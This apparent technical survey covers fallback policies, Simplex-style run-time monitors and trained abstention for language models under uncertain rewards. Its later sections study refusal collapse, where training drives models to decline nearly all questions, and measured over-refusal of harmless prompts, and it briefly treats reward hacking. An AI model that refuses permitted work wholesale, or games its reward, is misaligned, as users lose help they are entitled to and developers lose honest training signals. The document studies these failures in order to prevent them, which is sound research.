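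Two further experiments suggest why the method works. Steering the model's activations on the prompt combined low hacking with high accuracy better than steering them on the response. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking or reduce it. The method needs no flag and no change to the reward, so it is easy to try. But it doesn't limit how far the answers can move, so it offers no guarantee like the χ² bound if the policy learns to hack without changing how it represents the prompt.

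## Handing over to a trusted policy

A fallback passes each flagged decision to a trusted policy or a safe default, and the developer can optimise freely everywhere else. A larger β, by contrast, leaves every decision to the trained policy and only slows its movement away from the reference policy. In the methods below, fixed code makes the switch, rather than a model trained to choose a fallback for itself.

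### Copying the baseline where data is thin

The best-studied version comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a policy from a log of past decisions and can't try anything new. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call the policy that produced the log the baseline, and use it as the fallback. Their method, SPIBB, has five steps:

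1. Count how often each action occurs in each situation in the log.
2. Flag every pair of situation and action whose count is below a threshold.
3. Estimate from the log what each action leads to and what reward it earns.
4. Give each flagged action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
5. Give all the remaining probability to the unflagged action with the highest estimated value.

The last two steps repeat, with fresh value estimates for the new policy, until the policy stops changing.

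Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The actions appear in the log 100, 3 and 50 times, and the count threshold is 10. Their estimated values are 1, 5 and 2, so the action with only three examples looks best by far.

| Action | Count | Estimated value | Baseline | No constraint | KL penalty, β = 4 | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
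| Second (flagged) | 3 | 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Third | 50 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

The KL penalty moves probability towards the doubtful action and away from the third action, which has much better support. SPIBB leaves the doubtful action at 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to the third action.

If the second action is really worth −5, the baseline earns −0.6 on average, the KL-penalised policy −1.95 and SPIBB −0.1. SPIBB would beat the baseline by 0.5 whatever the second action was worth, because both policies take that action equally often.

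Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule that lets training lower a flagged action's probability but not raise it. In the example this changes nothing, since the second action looks best. If the second action's estimated value were 0, the looser rule would drop that action and give the third action all the probability. The looser rule usually did better in their experiments, but it has no guarantee.

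### What the guarantee is worth

For the strict rule, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ the new policy is worth at least as much as the baseline minus

(4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)) − estimated gain

N is the threshold, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, V is the largest possible value, and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The first term allows for errors in the estimates, and halving it requires quadrupling N.

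*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) applies this formula to a toy task with 25 situations, in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. To guarantee with 95% probability a score at most 8 points below the baseline's, the threshold has to be 1,832,114. The baseline scored 29.5, so the guaranteed score is only 21.5, and choosing actions at random scores 20.7. The threshold that worked best in practice was 7, which gives an error term of about 4,100 points in a task whose returns lie between 0 and 80.

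*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightens the proof by treating each action with many possible outcomes as a chain of two-way choices. The data requirement then grows with the logarithm of the number of situations rather than in proportion to it. With 100 situations, however, the proof still requires over 10 million examples of an action before changing that action's probability, which is far too many to be practical. The evidence for SPIBB therefore comes from experiments with a hand-tuned threshold.

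### Experiments

Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments on small tasks 100,000 times, with a new log each time, and measured the average of the worst 1% of runs as well as the overall average. On a five-by-five grid, ordinary training beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log held only one or two examples of them. SPIBB avoided such policies, with a slight exception when the threshold was low and the log held only ten episodes.

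A rival method subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the count falls, much like the discounts for uncertain rewards. At a penalty strength of 0.003, it did as well as SPIBB on average, though a few runs on small logs performed very badly. At 0.004 the policy stopped trying to reach the goal, and at 0.002 the penalty had practically no effect. Scholl and colleagues found a similar pattern over 10,000 runs on each of two tasks. Methods that penalise uncertain actions had better averages, but methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially when data was scarce.

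The quality of the baseline matters a lot. When Laroche and colleagues used a poor one, ordinary training was both better and safer than SPIBB on small logs, because SPIBB copied the baseline's mistakes.

### A budget in place of a threshold

An action with 9 examples and an action with 11 are almost equally uncertain, but a threshold of 10 freezes one and frees the other. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget ε for each situation:

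sum over actions of e(a) · |π(a) − π_b(a)| ≤ ε

π_b is the baseline and e(a) is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the count. If e is 1 divided by that square root, it equals 0.10, 0.58 and 0.14 for the three actions above. With a budget of 0.1, training can move 0.41 of the probability from the first action to the third, or only 0.15 from the first to the second. Moving it to the second gains more on the estimated values, so the probability of that doubtful action rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The soft version therefore limits how far training can move from the baseline, but does not strictly hand over to it.

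Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB in experiments, but Scholl and colleagues showed that its safety proof fails. The proof assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow much from one step to the next. If an action leads to n situations equally often, each of them has about 1/n of the data, so the uncertainty there is at least √n times as large on average. When the discount factor γ is above about 0.71, two such situations are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring that the new policy look at least as good as the baseline in every situation, which made the results slightly worse.

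### When nobody knows the baseline

SPIBB needs the baseline's exact probabilities, which a log of doctors' decisions doesn't contain. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate them from the log, which adds an error that no choice of threshold can remove. If a threshold could remove it, they point out, a developer could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do at least as well as that policy.

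The test used a simulated helicopter, with 1,000 logs of each size. In the table, the low score is the score 99% of runs exceeded.

| Method | Average, 3,000 steps | Low score, 3,000 steps | Average, 10,000 steps | Low score, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Ordinary training | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Reward penalty | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
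| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft version, true baseline | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft version, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |

With 10,000 steps, the reward penalty scored higher on average than SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but its low score was far worse. The low score should probably matter more to a developer who can deploy only one of the resulting policies.

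### From counts to a reward model for text

Language model training avoids one of these problems, because the developer has the reference policy and can compute its probabilities exactly. SPIBB's count is much harder to carry over. SPIBB counts examples of what an action led to and what it earned, and its estimates of both approach the truth as the count rises. When a language model writes, the next situation is the text so far plus one more token, so only the reward is uncertain. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring the ibuprofen answer repeatedly doesn't correct an error in its score.

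The flag therefore has to come from another signal, such as disagreement in an ensemble or distance from the human comparisons. Neither has a known relation to the size of the reward's error, so the guarantee no longer applies. Simão and colleagues saw uncertainty estimates as the main limitation of SPIBB on larger tasks, since a method that relies on caution has to catch every doubtful case. A missed flag also does more harm than under a KL penalty, because SPIBB puts all the probability not reserved for flagged actions on the unflagged action with the highest estimated value. Keeping an ordinary KL penalty on unflagged answers would be sensible.

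A developer also can't list every possible answer and fix the probability of the flagged ones. A simpler rule is to draw an answer from the trained policy and, if the flag fires, throw it away and draw one from the reference policy. If the trained policy's answers trigger the flag a share F of the time, any flagged answer y ends up with probability

F · π_ref(y)

This is never more than the reference policy's own probability, so the rule satisfies the looser version of SPIBB automatically.

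Suppose the reference policy gives the ibuprofen answer and the pharmacist answer half the time each. Training on the mean reward of 1.2 at β = 1 raises the ibuprofen answer to 77%. If the flag fires on every ibuprofen answer and the system replaces each one with a new draw from the reference policy, the patient still hears that ibuprofen is fine 38% of the time (0.77 · 0.5). If that answer might be dangerous, the fallback should be a fixed reply about seeing a pharmacist.

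### Switching controllers at run time

Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, whose design switches between a high-performance system and a high-assurance one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that determines which of them is in control. Engineers then have to verify only the safe controller, the monitor and the switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the design for systems too complex to verify completely.

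The Simplex monitor is designed to detect danger, whereas SPIBB flags missing data. The monitor should trigger when a well-understood car is heading for a wall, but it need not trigger on an unfamiliar, harmless road. Designing the monitor is the hard part. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor computes every position a car could reach over a short period, assuming that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction. If that vehicle brakes or turns, the prediction may be wrong.

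A verified controller is safe only from certain starting points, so the monitor has to switch to it early enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks twice a second, the car may cover another 10 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch at 50 metres from an obstacle. If it switches at 30 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second even if the safe controller brakes as hard as possible.

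### Three hard cases

Doing nothing may be harmless before a task starts but not halfway through it. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted half of the old ones when its reward estimate is flagged as unreliable. With the payoffs from the ibuprofen example, finishing is worth 10 if the agent's plan is right and −90 if it is wrong. Stopping now leaves the company with two incomplete databases, worth −50. The agent should finish if its plan has more than a 40% chance of being right, compared with 90% if stopping were worth 0. At 80%, finishing is worth −10 on average, which is much better than the −50 from stopping.

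The reference policy may also be worse than the policy it replaces. Flags often fire on unfamiliar inputs, and the reference policy may be weak on the same ones. It may also have been trained less to refuse harmful requests. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 2% of all prompts but 30% of flagged prompts, while the trained policy does so for 20% of flagged prompts. Over 1,000 flagged prompts, the fallback raises the number of harmful answers from 200 to 300, even though the reference policy looks safe on average. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same objection to SPIBB, which is guaranteed only to perform about as well as a baseline that is assumed to be safe.

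A sudden handover to a person can fail even if the person is an excellent driver or clinician. If a car gives 4 seconds' warning and the driver needs 10 seconds to look up and understand the road, nobody is properly in control for 6 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 180 metres in that time. A clinician who takes over a long conversation with a patient in pain has the same problem over a longer timescale.

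### Conditions for a safe fallback

A fallback policy, like a stronger judge, has to do better on the flagged cases than what it replaces. It also has to keep harm on those cases below an absolute limit. If people check the fallback's answers to 300 randomly chosen flagged prompts and find none harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 1%, as long as future flagged prompts resemble these.

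A shield can enforce the limit if the developer can list the unsafe states. Galesloot and colleagues use the log to put a range around the probability of each outcome, then block actions whose worst-case chance of reaching the goal safely is too low. SPIBB chooses among the remaining actions. In most of their tests on four tasks, this prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance. The shield requires a list of possible transitions as well as unsafe states, and nobody has either list for a chat assistant. It is also very conservative when data is scarce. At 95% confidence, the margin on a single probability is 0.14 with 100 examples but 0.78 with three, so a shield might well block the flagged action that SPIBB copies.

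The fallback also has to work from the point at which it takes over, and SPIBB's proof depends on this. The baseline produced the log, so the log records what happens when the baseline carries on after each action that training can select. There is no such record of a reference language model continuing the trained policy's drafts. If the draft already contains "Yes, that's fine", the reference model will probably go on agreeing, so the system should discard the draft and start again.

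The system needs a tested way out before it takes any step it can't undo. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) includes one in its switching mechanism. A provably safe controller can be hard to build, so an unverified one proposes a sequence of commands and the decision module checks it. If a later check takes too long, the system follows the last sequence that passed. The equivalent for the database agent is to back up the data and test the restore before deleting anything. Stopping halfway is then only an inconvenience, so the fallback's value is close to 0 again.

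When the fallback is a person, the system has to warn them early enough for them to take over. If it can't, it needs an automatic response, such as slowing a car and pulling over, which should continue until the person confirms that they are in control. Telling a patient to wait for a clinician is an adequate response only if waiting is safe and a clinician will reply.

Finally, a fallback needs a rule for when it ends. In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller keeps control forever, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The version proposed in that paper retrains the neural controller while the safe one is in charge and can then hand control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the return only once the system is safe and stable. For a language model, getting no flag on the next message isn't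 enough to end the fallback if the conversation still relies on the answer that was flagged.

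## Refusal as a learned action

A developer can also train the model itself to decide when to fall back, instead of using fixed code. The model can decline a problem, for example by answering "I don't know", and receives a reward for declining that lies between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer. It has to use that one reward to learn both how to solve problems and which ones to decline.

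### Paying for "I don't know"

Training on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess therefore never scores worse than an admission of ignorance, so training favours guessing. Telling the trained model that wrong answers are penalised does little to change this. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time.

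The alternative is to build the stakes into the training reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for success, c for falling back and 0 for an error. This is the scoring scheme behind Chow's rule, rescaled. Adding λ to each of the scores +1, 0 and −λ, then dividing by 1 + λ, gives 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0. The fallback reward c is therefore also Chow's threshold, which is 0.82 at λ = 4.5.

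### How the reward and the KL penalty fade together

Training adjusts parameters to favour whatever scored well, rather than comparing the chance of success with a threshold. Che and colleagues prove that, under the same payoffs, this can produce a model that refuses everything.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training can raise or lower. If the answer is right with probability q, answering is worth m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average and refusing is worth 0. The two forces on v are then

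push from the reward = σ′(v) · m

pull from the KL penalty = −β · σ′(v) · (v − v₀)

where v₀ is the reference policy's value and σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). This shared factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.0099 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As answering becomes rare, the reward loses its power to bring answers back, and the KL penalty loses its power to restore the reference policy's behaviour at the same rate.

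The KL penalty is also too small to rule out total refusal. If the reference policy answers 88% of the time, a policy that never answers has a KL divergence from it of log(1/0.12), or 2.12. At β = 0.01, that lowers the reward by only 0.02 points. A penalty on the reverse divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's, would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero. Che and colleagues show that this penalty would keep the answer rate above a minimum, but RLHF doesn't normally use it.

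The shared factor would do no lasting harm if every question had its own v, because it multiplies both forces and so doesn't change the point where they balance, v = v₀ + m/β. Each question would eventually settle close to Chow's rule. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 20% chance on the rest. At λ = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. A parameter that raises or lowers the answer rate on all questions responds to the average of these, −1.475, so training lowers the rate and the model stops answering easy questions as well as hard ones. By then, the gradient that could have taught it to treat them differently is close to zero.

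Che and colleagues' proof needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share an internal signal of limited range, from which the model decides whether to answer.
- Abstaining is a discrete action that the model takes during training.

If any one of these is missing, the collapse doesn't occur in the class of models they analyse. The collapse is also hard to spot in the usual training log, because the average reward rises towards zero as coverage disappears. Refusing earns 0, whereas answering everything earned less than 0.

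### Ten steps to silence

The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and a mix of short factual questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The first token of each reply had to mark it as either an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model usually got right.

In all three runs, the median answer probability on those questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so forgetting doesn't explain the drop.

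Che and colleagues used a control to trace the damage to the reward signal on questions the model usually got wrong. When they removed that signal and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random numbers, the median answer probability stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. In the collapsed model, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was 0 and the KL gradient was below 0.0000000002. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

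They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model once. It was already fairly cautious when given the option to abstain, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its answer probability stayed at about 0.0001 for some 6,000 steps, while the control rose to 93% within ten steps. The collapsed model's median answer probability returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the mean was only 0.65, so it was still refusing many questions it could answer. The theory predicts such late recoveries, but few developers would keep paying for a run that had refused nearly everything for thousands of steps.

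These results all come from one model family answering short questions, with a dedicated position for the decision to refuse. Nobody has yet tested whether free-form refusals collapse in the same way.

### Group normalisation replaces the penalty

The experiment above used RLOO, a training method that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group. GRPO also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which causes a separate problem once answers are rare.

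In a group of eight replies where seven refuse and one answers wrongly, with a penalty of λ = 4.5, the average reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65. If that answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. Changing the penalty to 1 or 100 would not change either advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In general, when one of G replies answers and the rest refuse, the answer's advantage is ±√(G − 1).

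The effective penalty is therefore 1, and the threshold drops from 0.82 to 0.5. On a question with a 60% chance of a right answer, the designed score for answering is −1.2, but the average advantage is +0.53, so training encourages answering. Once answers become common enough that groups often contain several, the original penalty takes effect again and pushes the answer rate back down. Che and colleagues find that the model settles at an answer rate roughly proportional to 1/G on such questions, so the group size determines how often it refuses. Discarding groups in which every reply is a refusal and sampling new ones doesn't help, because the expected reward signal per sampled reply stays the same.

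### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues' repair is to take refusal out of training altogether. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence s between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − s)²

The squared term has the highest expected value when the reported confidence s equals the true chance of being right. The model always reports s, so there is no rare action whose gradient can vanish. The developer applies Chow's threshold to s only at deployment.

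The weight α determines whether higher accuracy raises the expected reward. With perfectly calibrated confidence and a probability q of being right, the expected reward is 1 + (α − 1)q + q². At α = 0, a model with a 40% chance of being right gets 0.76, but it could get the full 1 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. Any α above 1 makes the expected reward increase with accuracy at every q. At α = 1, the marginal gain from higher accuracy is zero at q = 0, so a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no incentive to start improving.

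In a simulation at λ = 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions, while a model trained to refuse answered none. Using the confidence report instead led to answers on 44.2% of questions and earned 97% of the best score. In language models with 1.5 billion parameters, training with α = 2 raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and also raised accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%. A small probe read these models' confidence from their activations, so these results don't test models that state their confidence in words, such as "I'm 70% sure".

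### Keeping the fallback and changing the objective

A report on a finished answer is little use to an agent that has already deleted the wrong file. Arora and colleagues keep the fallback as something the model does, and change what training maximises. For each problem, their method GracefulRL maximises

(1 − c) · log(chance of success) + c · log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Its gradient therefore stays substantial when success is rare, whereas an ordinary reward gradient fades.

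Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at one problem with a fallback reward of c = 0.4, and 2 succeed, 4 fall back and 10 fail. The average reward is 0.225, so ordinary training without rescaling gives each success an advantage of +0.775 and each fallback +0.175. GracefulRL gives them +0.304 and +0.004. A fallback's advantage is therefore 23% of a success's in ordinary training and about 1% in GracefulRL.

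The difference grows as training continues. Ordinary training keeps encouraging the fallback on a problem as long as the model's real attempts succeed less often than c, however few of those attempts are left. GracefulRL stops encouraging it once errors make up less than 1 − c of the replies to that problem, provided at least one reply succeeds. If no reply succeeds, it keeps encouraging the fallback, which teaches the model to give up on hopeless problems.

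Arora and colleagues first tried a maze in which a small network could go to a distant goal or a nearby safe square. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.4, networks trained with either GRPO or RLOO soon went there every time. At a reward of 0.1, the network rarely chose the safe square. At 0.2, it sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 upwards, it ended up always choosing the safe square. GracefulRL worked across this range of rewards.

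They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, with each prompt instructing the model to use one of five levels of caution. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the error rate fell from 79.1% under the least cautious instruction to 8.9% under the most cautious, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Nearly all of the avoided errors became abstentions. A smaller model trained with RLOO at c = 0.4 abstained on every problem, while GracefulRL reached 21% success with 58% abstention.

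This robustness has a drawback that the headline figures don't show. If a model's chance of success on a problem is fixed at q, below c, the new objective is maximized by attempting the problem (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. At c = 0.8 and q = 0.1 that is 22%, whereas under Chow's rule the model would never attempt it. The AIME result fits this. Errors of 79.1% leave at most 20.9% for success, so the cautious setting succeeded on at most 17.8% of problems. With a reward of 0.8 for falling back, its average reward was at most 0.76, while a model that always fell back would have averaged 0.80. A developer whose real payoffs put the threshold at 0.8 would therefore need a higher c or an extra filter on hard problems like these.

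The last test was Minesweeper, where one bad move ends the game. Clearing the board counted as success, surviving without clearing it counted as falling back, and hitting a mine counted as failure. MaxRL, the comparison method, trains only for success.

| Training method | Fallback reward | Boards cleared | Mines hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | none | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
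| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

A moderate fallback reward improved both columns. Without one, the model hit far more mines late in the game, when gambling was the only way left to earn any reward. The fallback may have taught it to keep the board in a safer state from which it could still win. Arora and colleagues haven't tried the method on coding agents or other long tasks.

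### Why simple rewards sometimes work

Several teams have trained models to abstain usefully with simple three-valued rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstention rose steadily on one group of questions and fell on another, so the policy wasn't drifting towards general refusal. Che and colleagues point out that group normalisation leaves a penalty unchanged only when it is 1. They also suspect that answering every question didn't lose points on the training data used in these successful cases.

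Experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with penalties (λ) from 0 to 20, allow a rough check of that explanation. With no penalty, the finished model got about 84% right and 16% wrong. For a model of that skill, answering everything scores better than abstaining on everything until λ reaches about 5. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, training went well, with errors falling below 2% and the models abstaining mostly on hard puzzles. At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model eventually refused everything. These problems began near the penalty at which Che and colleagues' first condition starts to hold, but the match is only approximate because the models were less skilled early in training.

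The condition is necessary for a collapse but doesn't guarantee one. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues also used a penalty of 10, so answering everything would have lost about a quarter of a point per problem. Errors fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and abstention settled at 34%. The model had already had some training on the task before that run.

A warm start, in which the agent first learns from worked examples, seems to reduce refusals greatly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent to answer questions that need several lookups. When they trained it from scratch, a refusal reward of 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of the time. When it had first learned from 5,000 worked examples, it refused 24% of the time with a reward of 0.2 and 44% with a reward of 0.8. An agent that can't yet search well has more reason to refuse, because its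 answers are rarely right and refusing takes much less work than searching.

The paper's fix sets the refusal reward separately for each question, at 1 − p^γ, where p is the success rate of an earlier version of the agent. At γ = 0.2, the reward is 0.13 for a question with a 50% success rate and 0.45 for one with a 5% rate. Another adjustment lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected. After a warm start, the method raised accuracy on the questions the agent answered from 56% to 66%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 55% to 53%. It requires a pass over all the training questions to estimate p, and may teach the agent to refuse more on subjects and languages where the original model performed poorly.

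### Learning to abstain or thresholding afterwards

Since learned refusal is this delicate, one alternative is to train the model only to answer well and put a threshold on its confidence later. Zhang and colleagues argue for this, even though they also found, as discussed earlier, that accuracy training weakens confidence signals. They start by criticizing comparisons of the two approaches that don't hold coverage, the share of questions answered, fixed. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right looks more truthful than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, but the second might do just as well on its most confident 5%.

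At equal coverage, a model can make fewer errors by answering better or by choosing better which questions to decline. TruthRL outperformed a baseline that declined whenever the original model's confidence fell below a threshold. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for semantic entropy, a good confidence measure that samples several answers and checks how much their meanings differ. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, which ordinary accuracy training also provides.

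Zhang and colleagues trained each model for accuracy alone, fitted a probe to its activations, and used a threshold on the probe's output to decide when to abstain. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the error rate on answered questions was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. The gap was 8.1 and 9.4 points against two other abstention methods. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from the one reasoning model, where it was 5 points, and the two methods were about level on the other models.

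The stronger argument for a threshold is control. Paying more for abstention ought to make a model abstain more, but for TruthRL on Qwen2.5-7B it barely did:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Coverage, Natural Questions | Coverage, PopQA | Coverage, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |

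Developers can't change how cautious these models are by retraining them with a different reward, but they can change a threshold with one line of code.

Arora and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. On their mathematics tests, GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors than a confidence threshold at every level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that trained abstention beat a threshold whenever errors carried a penalty. Both compared against RLCR, which rewards right answers and subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence. Apart from a constant, this is Che and colleagues' reward at α = 1, the borderline value they advise against. RLCR also relies on confidence the model puts into words, and neither comparison included a probe fitted after training. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GracefulRL. The question is still open, but the answer probably depends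 largely on the quality of the confidence signal.

That signal can also be a training target. A threshold works only if right answers rank above wrong ones, which is different from calibration. If two of four answers are right and all four have a confidence of 0.5, the confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate them. If the right ones have 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.8, calibration is poor, but a threshold of 0.85 separates them. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, therefore train on the ranking directly. They pool the answers to several questions, sort them by stated confidence, and give more weight to the most confident. With four answers, the reward for a right answer is 2.08 in first place, 1.08 in second, 0.58 in third and 0.25 in fourth, and a wrong answer gets a penalty of the same size. This gave a better trade-off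 between coverage and errors than RLCR on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide when to abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this with a frozen 14-billion-parameter model in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* Compared with a threshold on the model's own calibrated judgement of its answers, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, Natural Questions, it scored below a system that always abstained. Attempts to train the model itself to abstain were inconclusive, but they used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector.

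Thresholds often fail when the questions change. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, calibrated a threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts. When the stated threshold was 0.75, the calibrated one did worse than always abstaining. Leaving abstention to the model was even less dependable. Across 12 versions of small open models, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. A model that Moon trained to follow stated thresholds answered 1% of questions at 0.75, but more than 93% when asked to reply in a few words.

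Learned fallback has the advantage of working in the middle of a task, before there is a finished answer to assess. A threshold can work there too, given an estimate at each step of the chance of eventual success. In *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a probe makes this estimate at every token, and the system stops when it falls below the reward for abstaining. On olympiad problems, where the Phi-3 model was right 16% of the time, 64% of the remaining answers were right when the system stopped 90% of attempts, compared with 34% under earlier rules. But the probe estimates only whether the current attempt will succeed. It doesn't train the model to move towards positions it can safely leave, as GracefulRL may have done in Minesweeper.

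For single answers, accuracy training followed by a threshold on a refitted probe looks like the better default, because it can't collapse and the developer can adjust the threshold after training. For agents whose actions are hard to undo, GracefulRL has the better evidence so far, though most of it comes from one game.

### From wrong answers to doubtful rewards

All these studies concern doubt about whether an answer is correct, and each answer could be checked against a known solution during training. When a reward is flagged, the doubt is about whether the score is right. Nobody seems to have tested learned refusal with a reward model's uncertainty, so we can only infer what carries over.

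The collapse into constant refusal probably also happens with reward models, because the mathematics doesn't depend on where the score comes from. Suppose a stock reply, "please ask a professional", always scores 0, and the pipeline discounts uncertain rewards. The ibuprofen answer's discounted reward was −0.46, so training on that prompt strengthens the stock reply. If most medical prompts have disputed rewards, real answers score below zero on average. The policy could then learn to give the stock reply even where all ten reward models would score a real answer at +2. Average reward would rise throughout and hide the problem, so a developer who combines a heavy discount with an easy way to refuse should track how often the policy answers questions it is known to handle well.

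Confidence reports carry over less easily. Training them requires right and wrong outcomes, which a reward model can't supply. A report trained to predict the reward model's score would inherit its mistakes, so it would need human labels, like those for the 200 past answers in the earlier calibration example. The labels also have to be sound. Che and colleagues calculate that if a language-model judge sometimes gives credit for hedged answers, the calibration guarantee weakens in proportion to how often that happens. On matters of taste, a report can at best predict what share of people would approve.

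### What refusing too often costs

With the ibuprofen payoffs, a system that withholds more than 11.5 good answers for each harmful one does more damage than it prevents.

Recent measurements of needless refusal mostly concern requests that sound dangerous, where the model declines because of the topic rather than doubt about its answer. The measured rates vary widely. On open-ended medical questions in nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) found that none of four commercial models explicitly refused more than 0.44% of the time overall. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology research prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, although there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times.

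Refusals can also distort measurements. *BioFirewall* (2026) used language models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18 and 71. Each model's error rates therefore cover only the roughly half of the sequences it agreed to screen, and toxin stand-ins are underrepresented in that half.

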